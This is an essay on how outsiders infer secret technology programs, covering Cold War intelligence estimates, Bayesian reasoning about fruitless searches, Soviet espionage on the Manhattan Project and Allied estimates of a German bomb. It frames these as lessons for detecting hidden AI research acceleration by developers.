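# Inferring Secret Technology Programs from Outside: The Historical Record and What It Implies for Hidden AI Research Acceleration

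## What outsiders try to learn about a secret program, and from what traces

A secret program is an organised effort to develop a technology whose sponsors hide its existence, purpose, progress or scale. Since the 1940s, governments have worked hard to learn about one another's secret programs for atomic bombs, long-range missiles, biological weapons and code-making. They have mostly had to work from outside, forming estimates (reasoned judgments made without full access) from whatever they could observe. The same problem now arises with companies that develop artificial intelligence, because AI systems can take over part of the research that produces the next AI systems. If this sped up a developer's progress (AI research acceleration), the developer could keep quiet about it, and everyone else would have to infer it.

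### Four questions

An outsider may want to know whether a program exists, what it is for, how far along it is, and how large it is, and may be much more certain of some answers than others. Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, gives an example from the CIA, where he headed the Board of National Estimates. An officer reporting on photographs from a reconnaissance flight says there is a new airfield with a runway 10,000 feet long. He says it is almost certainly a military airfield. He adds that its owners could easily lengthen the runways and make it part of their system of strategic bases, and that it is possible they will.

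The photograph shows that the airfield exists and how big it is. Its military use is an inference from the aircraft on the ground and the look of the support buildings, and Kent puts the strength of that case at about 90 percent. The photograph provides almost no evidence about the airfield's future.

A missile test helps answer a different mix of questions. The Soviet Union's first flight of an intercontinental missile, in August 1957, settled whether it had such a program and what the program was for. The flight was also good evidence of progress, but it didn't show how many missiles there were, and American agencies disagreed about that until 1961. Much of the trouble in this history starts when a solid answer to one question makes people too confident about their answer to another.

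### What a program leaves behind

A trace is anything a program leaves that an outsider can observe. Eight kinds turn up again and again.

| Trace | Example | Question it bears on most |
|---|---|---|
| People | Physicists leave their universities and collect their mail from one post-office box in Santa Fe | Existence |
| Publications | American journals stop carrying papers on uranium fission | Existence, purpose |
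| Materials | Iraq tries to buy aluminium tubes that might suit uranium enrichment | Purpose |
| Buildings | American U-2 spy planes photograph Soviet aircraft factories | Size |
| Emissions | A plant that extracts plutonium releases krypton-85, a gas that air samples can pick up | Size |
| Tests | Radar in Turkey watches missiles fly from a Soviet test range | Progress |
| Finished products | Allied analysts read the serial numbers on captured German tanks | Size |
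| Insiders | German scientists come home from the Soviet Union and describe the missile work there | Purpose, progress |

The right-hand column is a rough guide. A source inside can sometimes answer all four questions, though a scientist who has gone home can describe only what he saw before he left. Materials are hard to interpret because many of them have more than one use. In 2002, most American agencies judged that Iraq's tubes were for enrichment, but others looking at the same tubes disagreed.

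Outsiders with little evidence about a secret program fill the gaps with assumptions. Raymond Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* describes how, between 1955 and 1957, American agencies projected that the Soviet Union would have 700 to 800 heavy bombers. They knew too little about the state of Soviet aviation and misjudged what the Soviet military would think it needed. The CIA then studied the aircraft factories in detail, using intelligence from U-2 flights, and by 1958 the feared "bomber gap" had dwindled away. The Soviet Union never fielded more than 150 heavy bombers, plus about 50 fitted out as tankers.

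That was an overestimate, but agencies did not always err in the same direction, so readers cannot correct for a consistent bias. In roughly the same years, as Garthoff records, they underestimated the Soviet force of medium bombers. They made both errors about the Soviet nuclear program within a few years. In a memorandum of August 1950, the CIA credited the Soviet Union with 25 atomic bombs, when it had no stockpile of ready weapons. By the mid-1950s the agencies were underestimating Soviet production of uranium-235, the bomb material. Mirror imaging (assuming that the other side reasons as you would) and worst-case estimating (leaning towards the most threatening plausible reading) contributed to some of the overestimates.

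### When finding nothing is evidence

Searches often find no trace of a secret program. Whether that should reassure anyone depends on how likely the search was to find a program if one existed. Finding nothing is excellent evidence that there is no program if the search would almost certainly have found one, but it is hardly any evidence if a program would have been easy to miss.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes this exact. Reading the upright bar as "given", and P as "the probability of":

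P(program | nothing found) = P(nothing found | program) × P(program) ÷ P(nothing found)

The last term adds the two cases in which a search finds nothing: a program exists but the search missed it, or no program exists.

Take some invented numbers. An outsider thinks it 50 percent likely that a rival has a program. If the program is a large one it needs a large plant. Say there is a 0.8 chance that the outsider's photographs cover the site, and a 0.9 chance that analysts who see the plant recognise it. The chance of spotting the program is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the chance of missing it is 0.28. If there is no program, the search certainly finds nothing (ignoring false alarms). After a fruitless search the outsider's belief should be

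(0.28 × 0.5) ÷ (0.28 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.14 ÷ 0.64, or about 22 percent.

Now suppose that the program, if it exists, is small enough to fit in an ordinary building, and that the same search would spot it with probability 0.05. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the program exists is 0.475 ÷ 0.975, or about 49 percent, barely below the 50 percent the outsider started with.

Outsiders seldom know beforehand which sort of program to expect. An outsider might start with a 25 percent probability for a large program, 25 percent for a small one and 50 percent for none. The fruitless search lowers the probability of a large program to about 9 percent, but raises that of a small one to about 29 percent and that of none to about 62 percent. So finding nothing can make an outsider less likely to believe there is any secret program, but more likely to believe there is a small one.

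In real cases, a rival can lower the chance of recognition through denial and deception, meaning hiding traces and planting false ones. If camouflage cuts the 0.9 in the example to 0.3, a blank search for the large plant leaves belief at about 43 percent instead of 22, and the outsider may not know that the chance of recognition has fallen. A second search as good as the first, and independent of it, would lower belief from 22 percent to about 7. But if the plant is underground, the second set of photographs will miss it for the same reason as the first, and ten more sets will add very little.

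Silence can also have two opposite explanations. In 1958 and 1959 the Soviet Union went a long time without testing its intercontinental missile. US Air Force intelligence concluded that the missile worked and was already being deployed, while the CIA, Army and Navy thought the designers had run into problems. Anyone who found both explanations plausible would have expected the pause about equally under either, so by Bayes' rule it should barely have changed their beliefs. According to Garthoff, satellite photographs, a different kind of trace, settled the question in 1961 by showing that the Soviet Union had deployed only a handful of missiles.

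### Capabilities, intentions and what nobody knows

A program's existence, purpose, progress and size mostly concern its capabilities, or what it could do. Governments also want to know its leaders' intentions, or what they have decided to do with it. During the early Cold War, American agencies wrote separate estimates of capabilities and intentions, and by Garthoff's account virtually all of the effort went into capabilities.

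Figures can look like knowledge even when they are wrong. In April 1950 the CIA circulated an estimate that the Soviet Union might have 200 atomic bombs by the middle of 1954, and judged that even 200 bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The military intelligence offices and the State Department's intelligence bureau all dissented from that judgment, and two months later the CIA gave it up under pressure. NSC 68, the policy paper that set the American course in the Cold War, used the figure of 200, which turned out to be somewhat inflated, and left out the judgment about Soviet intentions.

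Intelligence writers also distinguish secrets from mysteries. The Butler Review, the 2004 British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, describes secrets as things that intelligence can in principle uncover and mysteries as essentially unknowable, such as what a leader truly believes (quoted in geopolitic.ro, 2024). Sheen (2022), in *Review of Sensemaking*, quotes a similar division between puzzles and mysteries. The number of Soviet nuclear missiles was a puzzle because it had a definite answer, while mysteries concern future events that could go either way. Here, a secret is a fact that someone inside knows, and a mystery is a question that nobody, inside or out, can yet answer.

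Capabilities and intentions both seem able to be either secrets or mysteries. The Butler Review counts an enemy's intentions among the knowable things, which is reasonable because a spy might learn of a decision once a leader has made it. Before then there is no decision to learn, which is Kent's point about the airfield, whose owners "may not yet have made up their minds". Capabilities are often mysteries when the technology is new. The engineers themselves may not know whether their design will work, or whether it will take two years or ten, so even a spy who copied all their papers would learn only their best guess.

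Garthoff adds that Soviet plans were partly a reaction to American ones, which American estimators almost never took into account. They treated the threat as fixed but hard to see, when their own government's response to the estimates was helping to shape it.

### How a National Intelligence Estimate is made

Much of the record of outsiders' judgments consists of National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), the formal joint judgments of US intelligence agencies, with any dissents attached. The system dates from October 1950, when Walter Bedell Smith became Director of Central Intelligence.

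The classic process for producing a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE) began when a senior official or body, often the National Security Council, asked for one. The CIA's Office of National Estimates wrote terms of reference, which set out the questions that mattered whether or not anyone could answer them. The agencies sent in written contributions, the office's staff drafted a text, and the Board of National Estimates revised it. Representatives of the agencies then argued through the draft paragraph by paragraph, and the agency heads met to approve it, with the Director of Central Intelligence presiding. The estimate was the Director's, so the other agencies could not outvote him, but any of them could put its disagreement in a footnote. An ordinary NIE took six to eight weeks, and the big ones on Soviet forces could take six to eight months. A Special NIE answered one urgent question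 and could move much faster. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, one officer drafted an estimate of Soviet intentions in about half an hour, and the committee approved it the same night.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* (2011) describes a similar later procedure, with a Director of National Intelligence in charge and a National Intelligence Council running the drafting. It also includes a complaint from John McLaughlin, a former deputy head of the CIA who had overseen the process, that negotiation waters the judgments down. The footnotes partly protect against this. They also show that the phrase "American intelligence believed" can mislead, since on Soviet missiles the Army and Navy were for years much closer to the truth than the Air Force.

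Estimates also need careful wording. In March 1951 an NIE called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". When a State Department official asked Kent what odds he had in mind, he said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his fellow board members, who had all agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

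With a colleague he drew up a scale on which "almost certain" meant about 93 percent, "probable" about 75 and "probably not" about 30. It persuaded some people but never became a rule. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, reviewed 379 declassified NIEs from 1964 to 1994 and found that only 16 (4 percent) expressed any probability in numbers. More than half of the estimates examined a single possibility without explaining the alternatives. They also complain that estimators confuse likelihood, which is how probable a thing is, with confidence, which is how good the evidence for that probability is. One can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. These habits make estimates hard to check afterwards, because hardly any outcome could prove a "serious possibility" wrong.

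### How the truth comes out

Occasionally an estimate can be checked within weeks. In September 1962, a Special National Intelligence Estimate described Soviet deployment of offensive missiles in Cuba as unlikely, but in October a U-2 photographed the missiles there. The CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* ranks this among the worst blunders American estimators have made.

More often, the answer comes only after a war or a government ends. Victors capture papers, as the Allies captured those of the German nuclear physicists in 1945. Inspectors enter the buildings, as they did in Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Archives open, and people who worked on the program write memoirs. None of these sources is fully reliable. States choose which files to release, memoirists have reputations to protect, and the program's owners have time to remove evidence before inspectors arrive.

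Finding that an estimate was false is also different from finding that it was badly made, because even a careful estimate can be wrong. The Council on Foreign Relations' *National Intelligence Estimates* quotes a US Senate committee's July 2004 finding that most of the major judgments in the 2002 Iraq estimate either overstated the underlying reports or were not supported by them. This criticism of the estimate's reasoning would have held even if inspectors had found a bomb.

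In the early Cold War, the intelligence agencies tried to assess their own accuracy systematically through "postmortems" and "validity studies," but Marchio notes in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* that they eventually abandoned the effort. Outsiders instead have to rely on the cases that have come to light. These leave out programs that stayed hidden in countries whose archives are still closed, so they probably make detection look easier than it was.

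## How the Soviet Union learned of the Manhattan Project: missing papers and spies

The Manhattan Project was the wartime American, British and Canadian effort that produced the first atomic bombs. The three countries kept it secret from the Soviet Union, their ally, which found out through two different traces. One was a gap in the physics journals, which anyone with a good library could notice. The other was a stream of documents from spies, which began in 1941. The dates don't support the popular version, in which the gap came first and the Soviet bomb project began after a young physicist noticed it and wrote to Stalin.

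### The journals go quiet

At the end of 1938, physicists discovered that a uranium nucleus can split (fission) when a neutron strikes it. If each fission released enough new neutrons to split further nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction, and perhaps an explosion. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had moved to New York, wanted to keep such results from Nazi Germany. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian Spencer Weart uses letters and telegrams to trace Szilard's first attempt, in the spring of 1939. Under the plan, authors would still send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but editors would delay printing them, and manuscripts would circulate privately among laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark.

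Leading American and British physicists agreed, some of them reluctantly, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris did not. The team doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact, and an American news service seemed to have already revealed the important facts. In April they published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments.

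The second attempt succeeded gradually. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939. In America, Szilard held back a paper on nuclear reactors in February 1940. That spring Enrico Fermi, under protest, held back a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting that reactors could make a new fissionable element, later called plutonium. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter describing the first step towards that element, written by two Berkeley physicists who had not seen its connection to fission.

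Protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a Wisconsin physicist who sat on a committee of the National Research Council, wrote to journal editors and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled what American journals published about fission. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official history of the bomb project, dates Breit's first proposal to April. The withheld papers had to wait until after the war. According to APS News (2024), the editor of the *Physical Review* sent a batch of them for publication in March 1946.

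The government had no part in this. Its uranium committee was nearly inactive, and President Roosevelt did not approve exploring a bomb until October 1941. The silence therefore began more than a year before there was much of a program to hide. A Soviet reader who noticed the missing papers in late 1940 and concluded that America was building a bomb would have been wrong.

The censorship was public knowledge. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications, and said that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one for lack of non-secret research. By then, papers had become scarce on other subjects as well as fission.

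### Flyorov's letter

Soviet physicists were well placed to notice the missing papers. They had learned of fission from foreign journals in February 1939, and when two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, surveyed the subject, they cited nearly all the main papers then in print. These details come from Дьяков and Гуревич (2013), *Участие в атомном проекте СССР* ("Participation in the Soviet Atomic Project"), a documentary history of the Leningrad institute where Soviet nuclear physics began.

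Georgy Flyorov had worked at that institute. In 1940 he and a colleague discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split with no neutron striking them. By 1942 he was a junior air force officer. Linda Hall Library's *Georgy Flyorov* (2026) tells the familiar story, in which Flyorov searched the journals and found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published on fission for two years. He concluded that both sides must be working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a Soviet one, and Stalin promptly set up a program.

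The missing papers were good evidence that somebody was doing secret work on fission, because physicists in several countries had stopped publishing in a crowded field with obvious military use. The missing papers were much weaker evidence of a program to build a bomb, because countries at war would hide fission research whether or not anyone had decided to build one.

Germany shows why missing papers were hard to interpret. German journals had also stopped publishing fission research, yet David Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that the Germans in effect decided not to go ahead, and that their whole uranium project probably involved about 1,000 people. If Flyorov thought that both sides were building bombs, he was right about the Allies and wrong about Germany, but he could not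 have learned this from the journals.

The absence of papers also could not show Soviet physicists which method to use. In November 1940 Igor Kurchatov, who later ran the Soviet project, reviewed the prospects for a chain reaction. He considered combining uranium with heavy water, and thought that otherwise it might take very effective new ways of separating isotopes. Fermi's withheld measurement would have pointed him to ordinary carbon. Weart thinks publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war, since German physicists made their own measurement of carbon, got the wrong answer and gave up on it. In 1942 Flyorov sent Kurchatov pages of calculations and a sketch of a bomb, but he had worked these out from his own physics, not from the missing papers.

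The dates show what the letter could have caused.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1941 | The text of a secret British report on the bomb reaches Moscow |
| December 1941 | Flyorov, on leave from his air force course, argues in Kazan for resuming uranium research |
| April 1942 | Flyorov writes to Stalin |
| June 1942 | A government commission recalls Flyorov and other physicists from the army |
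| 28 September 1942 | Stalin signs a directive to find out whether a uranium bomb is possible |
| October or November 1942 | Kurchatov reads the intelligence for the first time |
| Spring 1943 | Work on the project really begins |

About six months before Flyorov wrote, Moscow had already heard from inside the British program. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*, and Дьяков and Гуревич say nobody has established what happened to the originals. One of Flyorov's letters did reach Sergei Kaftanov, who oversaw science for the wartime State Defense Committee. Kaftanov happened to have visited the Berlin laboratory that discovered fission and knew what the letter was about.

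The recall in June suggests that somebody took Flyorov seriously. But Holloway traces the September directive to a report on German bomb work that reached Stalin by a different route, and to the physicist Abram Ioffe, who drafted the text. Two other accounts, *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry* and Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, also credit intelligence with reviving the Kremlin's interest. The response was also not prompt, since five months passed between the letter and the directive. The directive asked only for a feasibility study, and the new laboratory opened in August 1943 with a staff of eleven. Flyorov's letter probably helped get a few physicists released from military service, but it is hard to credit it with much more.

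### The British report, and why Beria distrusted it

The report that reached Moscow in October 1941 came from the MAUD Committee, six physicists whom the British government had asked whether a bomb was possible. They answered that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough, that building a bomb would take two or three years, and that a particular method of separating the isotopes would work. John Cairncross, one of five Soviet agents recruited at Cambridge, passed the report to Anatoly Gorsky, the head of Soviet intelligence in London. It revealed the program's existence, purpose, method and progress, but Moscow did not act on it.

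Holloway gives two reasons for the delay. First, the German army was driving on Moscow, and a weapon three years away could wait. Second, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected that the intelligence was planted to trap the Soviets, because the Cambridge agents were sending so much good material.

The suspicion had some logic. A careful deceiver passes on a good deal of true information to win trust for the false part, so good material alone could not clear the agents. Beria needed evidence that British intelligence would have found hard to fake. An independent second source would help, and so would checking the material against the laws of physics, provided he had physicists who could do it.

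### Kurchatov's evaluations

That job went to Kurchatov. When he read a translation of the MAUD report late in 1942, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought, and that the report was clearly the work of very good physicists. On 27 November he sent Vyacheslav Molotov, the minister then in charge, a proposal to recruit Khariton, Zeldovich and others and set up a special committee.

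He kept reading as more material arrived. In mid-1943 he reported on 237 intelligence documents to Mikhail Pervukhin, a senior official on the project, and told him that the espionage had yielded "very important guidelines for our research" (quoted in Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995).

He could test the documents against the Soviet physicists' own earlier work. In 1941 Zeldovich and Khariton had calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile uranium, in a paper that the German invasion kept out of print until 1983. The British figure was 25 pounds, or about 11 kilograms. The match was reassuring, but slightly less so because both calculations built on a paper that Rudolf Peierls had published in Britain before the censorship took hold, and a mistake in his method could have misled both teams.

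When the physicists had no calculation to compare, they had to repeat measurements and derivations whose results Kurchatov already had. He could not say where his information came from, so some of his colleagues supposed that another Soviet team was working on the same problems, and others admired his scientific intuition. Repeating the work was slow, but it protected the spies and would have exposed false data.

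Stalin's government was slow to act on good information. In September 1944 Kurchatov told Beria that the concentration of scientific and engineering power abroad was unprecedented in the history of science, and that the Soviet situation was "completely unsatisfactory" (*Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, 1944). As late as May 1945 the two men were asking for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. The decree that made the bomb the state's first priority came on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the United States destroyed Hiroshima. Stalin had known about the Manhattan Project for years by then, so seeing the bomb work seems to have influenced him more than any report that it was being built.

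### The spies at Los Alamos

The most valuable reports came from Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German Communist who had taken refuge in Britain, joined the British bomb project and then offered what he knew to Soviet intelligence. He moved to Los Alamos in 1944.

His most important news concerned plutonium. The simplest bomb design is a gun that fires one piece of fissile material into another. This doesn't work with plutonium from a reactor, which splits spontaneously so often that stray neutrons would set off the chain reaction before the pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. The Americans therefore turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once. Flyorov had helped to discover spontaneous fission in uranium, but Holloway says that the problem with plutonium was totally new to the Soviet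 physicists, since they had no plutonium to measure.

Fuchs also supplied a rather detailed description of the implosion bomb. In an April 1945 cable, Moscow called his information "of great value", noted that it included the first news received there of the electromagnetic method of separating uranium, and asked him whether the bomb used fast or slow neutrons.

Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist just out of Harvard, offered his services to Soviet representatives in New York in 1944. He reported on isotope separation and passed on the implosion design. Getting the same design from two sources gave Moscow more reason to think it was not an American trick. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied a piece of the bomb's triggering mechanism. In all, Soviet agents in and around the project delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material.

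Historians took 70 years to identify Oscar Seborer, an engineer at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946, as a Soviet spy. The FBI eventually learned of his spying but kept it secret. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* reports that Harvey Klehr and John Earl Haynes identified him. An associate had told an informant that Seborer handed over "the formula for the 'A' bomb". That description is vague, and the two historians were still waiting for files that might show what he gave. Seborer moved to the Soviet Union in 1951 and died in Moscow in 2015.

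Even spies as well placed as these left gaps. In the summer of 1945 agents reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb on about 10 July and expected a yield of 5 kilotons. The test took place on 16 July, and the yield was about four times as large. Moscow had a copy of the design, but Holloway has found no document showing that it knew of the plan to use the bomb on Japan, and he believes that Hiroshima took Stalin by surprise.

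### Why the project's security failed

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, relied on compartmentalisation, which meant that each worker was to know only what the job required. His security officers tapped telephones, opened mail and investigated rumours. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* summarises the totals from the project's official history, which the US government has now declassified in full. Officers investigated more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 cases of suspected sabotage. They took corrective action in more than 1,200 violations of the rules on classified material.

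Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk, and some were even more innocent. In 1943 several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235 and said the power of God was greater. Investigators traced the sermons to a pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago and decided it was harmless.

Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that, despite all this effort, Groves's men caught no spies at Los Alamos. Fuchs was discovered only in 1949, after American codebreakers read some old Soviet cables.

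Compartmentalization is good at keeping a curious or talkative worker from learning more than his job requires, but it does little to stop a disloyal one whose job requires the secret itself. Fuchs worked on the theory of implosion, so he needed to know exactly what Moscow most wanted to learn. Compartmentalization also did nothing to stop Moscow from combining what its agents sent. Kurchatov could read reports from several agents side by side, which few people inside the project could do with the originals.

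Besides guarding against Soviet spies, Groves wanted to keep the project secret from Germany and Japan, and from Congress, which might have cut off the money. After the war he told Congress that his security force had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on rooting out disloyalty. The FBI and army intelligence shared the hunt for spies and did not get on. The project also needed nearly every good physicist, and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union at the time. It could hardly have turned away all the sympathisers, and far fewer than one employee in a thousand was a spy.

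### How much time the spies saved

Holloway thinks spying saved the Soviet Union somewhere between months and a few years. He estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the country could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, whereas it actually tested its first in August 1949. Soviet physics was strong, and its leading figures had worked out much of the theory before the German invasion, which is also why they could make such good use of what the spies sent. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1994 that spying saved about two years "according to some estimates". Mark Kramer, director of Cold War studies at Harvard, gives no figure in The Moscow Times but thinks the spies helped Soviet scientists much more than those scientists were willing to admit, chiefly by steering them away from false leads.

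Michael Gordin, another historian of the period, is more doubtful about how much the spying helped. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, he argues that a shortage of uranium and a ruined heavy industry slowed the Soviet project most. Groves had gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and stolen designs could not make up for the shortage. In *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin adds that the physicists spent so long checking the stolen data that they may have saved no time, though the data surely reduced their uncertainty a great deal.

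Good evidence supports his point about uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership didn't know where its uranium would come from. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, and about half of them were mining uranium or looking for it. Khariton recalled that when he and a colleague found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, Kurchatov said the find had saved them a year on their first experimental reactor.

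The disagreement is about which step limited the pace of the Soviet project. The Soviet Union tested its bomb within months of making its first plutonium metal, so the stolen design gained little if its designers would have worked out implosion by themselves before the plutonium was ready. If they would have missed it, the delay would have been long, because the alternative, a gun-type bomb, needs highly enriched uranium, and the Soviet plants produced none until 1951. That fits Holloway's date for a bomb without spies. Information about reactors could bring forward the plutonium itself. According to The New York Review of Books, Kurchatov decided after Hiroshima to follow the American route, and he knew that a reactor of uranium and graphite, a form of carbon, could make plutonium. A saving of one to three years seems likely, but nobody can separate the spies' share from that of Smyth's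 history, which the American government published days after Hiroshima and which Soviet engineers used as a textbook.

The hydrogen bomb offers a rough comparison. In 1948, before the Americans had found a design that worked, Fuchs gave Moscow one of their designs. The Soviet leadership set up two groups to study the problem, but only Zeldovich's received the stolen papers. Andrei Sakharov, who was in the other group, Igor Tamm's, thought of a different design, apparently with no help from intelligence. The Soviet Union tested his design first, in August 1953.

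## Allied estimates of the German atomic bomb and the Alsos mission

While Soviet agents were copying the Manhattan Project's papers, the project's leaders were trying to find out whether Germany was building a bomb too. They had no agent inside the German laboratories. From 1942 until late 1944 they feared that Germany was ahead of them, although Germany had dropped its attempt to build one in the summer of 1942.

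### Why American scientists thought Germany was ahead

American guesses at the German lead ranged from six months to two or three years. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, reviews the letters in which the scientists explained their reasons. Most of the reasons concern Germany's scientists and materials, which showed that it could mount a serious program but not that it had done so. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission. Werner Heisenberg, the most famous physicist still in Germany, had toured American universities in the summer of 1939 and turned down every job they offered him. Germany had taken the most productive uranium mine in Europe from Czechoslovakia before the war. Its wartime conquests added a large stock of Congolese ore in Belgium and access to cyclotrons (machines for bombarding atomic nuclei) in Paris and Copenhagen.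 It had also captured a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen and can help a reactor run by slowing its neutrons.

There was less evidence of actual work. In the summer of 1939, returning travellers reported that a large group in Berlin was trying to separate uranium isotopes. Peter Debye, a Dutch physicist whom the Germans had forced out of his Berlin institute, arrived in January 1940 and said that practically everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics was going in and out of the institute. By June 1942 these reports were more than two years old.

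The only news of German progress was a false rumour. No German reactor ever sustained a chain reaction, but on 1 June 1942 Leo Szilard told Arthur Compton, who was directing the early bomb research, that he had heard the Germans had got one going. Szilard had heard this from a friend, who had heard it from a son of the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer. On 15 July Compton wrote to a colleague that there was "apparently reliable information" to the same effect, and guessed that the German reactor might have been running for two or three months. He was probably relying on the same rumour. If so, it had come to be treated as reliable within six weeks without any new evidence.

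The scientists also estimated how soon Germany could succeed. Harold Urey, the discoverer of heavy water, reasoned that the Germans had started a year earlier and that it was unsafe to think them less efficient. The Americans needed two more years to get an isotope-separation plant running, so he concluded that the Germans would have one in a year, by the summer of 1943. Eugene Wigner, another physicist, projected American production plans onto Germany and expected the Germans to have material for at least one bomb by the same summer. Both estimates were mirror imaging, since only the starting date came from Germany. Assuming that the Germans had started first and worked equally fast guaranteed the conclusion that they were ahead.

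According to Houghton, the alarm came in 1942 because American physicists had found in the preceding months that a bomb would need less uranium and explode with more force than they had thought. They reasoned that if they could build one, Heisenberg could too. That same June, German physicists told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that with the resources at hand they could not build a bomb in less than three to five years, according to the introduction to *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* on GHDI, an online archive of German history. The bomb project ended there, though research on a reactor continued.

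None of this reached America. In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, admitted that "almost no real information is available", but he thought it entirely possible that Germany was six months or a year ahead. Some scientists in Chicago were so afraid of a radioactive attack on Christmas Day that they sent their families to the countryside.

### Searching from a distance

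Bush had already tried to find factories making bomb material. Such a factory would need a great deal of electricity, so he looked for suspicious growth in German power stations. He had given up by September 1942, because Germany had power to spare and a secret factory could draw on the existing grid without a new station.

A year later the army's chief of staff, George Marshall, put Leslie Groves in charge of all foreign atomic intelligence. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, advised Groves's intelligence officer, Robert Furman, to start with the specialists Germany could hardly build a bomb without, and gave him a list. He also suggested watching for interest in uranium, graphite, beryllium and heavy water, and testing rivers some miles downstream from any suspicious plant, because a large reactor makes its cooling water slightly radioactive.

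The river tests had to wait for Allied troops to reach a suitable river. In his memoir, *Alsos*, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit tells how an American officer filled bottles from the Rhine in Holland in the autumn of 1944. The water showed no unusual radioactivity. That was fair evidence against a large reactor upstream, but not against isotope separation, which leaves no such radioactivity, or against small experiments.

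Most of the intelligence work was routine. From January 1944, a small team in London under Major Horace Calvert searched German journals and newspapers for the whereabouts of physicists, questioned refugees, and found recent addresses for most of the people it was looking for. It measured the piles of ore outside the Joachimsthal uranium mine in aerial photographs from successive days, then used the ore's usual grade to work out the mine's rate of production. It also listed the refineries, pump makers, power plants and physics laboratories in Axis countries, and removed a site only when it had proof that the site was doing something other than atomic work.

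Friends of the German physicists also provided information. In the spring of 1944 Paul Scherrer, a Swiss physicist who had known Heisenberg for two decades, told the American wartime spy agency, the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), that laboratories were moving to the countryside, and mentioned the area around Hechingen in the south-west. In June an OSS agent in Rome saw a letter in which Heisenberg described his new surroundings as wooded and southern. These reports were useful for finding him later but were poor evidence about a bomb, since physicists would leave a city under bombardment whatever they were working on.

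Heavy water was more alarming. According to the New York Review of Books, the only use anyone could think of for a German stockpile was to start a chain reaction in uranium. Norwegian commandos wrecked the production cells in February 1943, but the Germans had repaired the plant by April, which HistoryNet lists among the good reasons for worry. American bombers attacked the plant that November. In February 1944 a Norwegian agent sank the ferry carrying the remaining heavy water towards Germany, and 26 of the 53 people aboard drowned. The Allies were right to infer a reactor project from the heavy water, but a bomb would have required much more, because the Germans would have had to run a large reactor for months and then build a plant to extract the plutonium.

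The Americans found so little evidence of a German bomb that they began to treat the lack of evidence as a sign of one. They knew a good deal about German rockets, mainly because people on the ground could watch the test flights, and the contrast made the atomic project look exceptionally well guarded. Fission research had become scarce in German journals, but issues smuggled out through neutral countries still carried papers on atomic physics and isotope separation that American censors would have stopped. Groves's analysts decided that the Germans had let these papers through as a trick. Because the analysts counted both secrecy and openness as evidence of a bomb, nothing in the German journals could have reassured them.

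### What the British had seen

The British had started worrying earlier. In 1940 the MAUD Committee listed German scientists who would matter to a bomb project, and British intelligence then followed their publications and searched university course lists to see which were still teaching. It knew that Germany had captured uranium in Belgium and wanted more heavy water from Norway. According to Houghton, it never found a link between the scientists, the materials and the enormous industrial effort that a bomb would take.

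British codebreakers had also read thousands of German messages and found no compelling evidence of work on a bomb, as Joshua Rovner points out in *Book Review Roundtable*, by Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues. The roundtable assesses a later book in which Houghton makes the same argument as in his history. Rovner says the Americans gave the codebreakers' finding too little weight because they had no direct access to the source.

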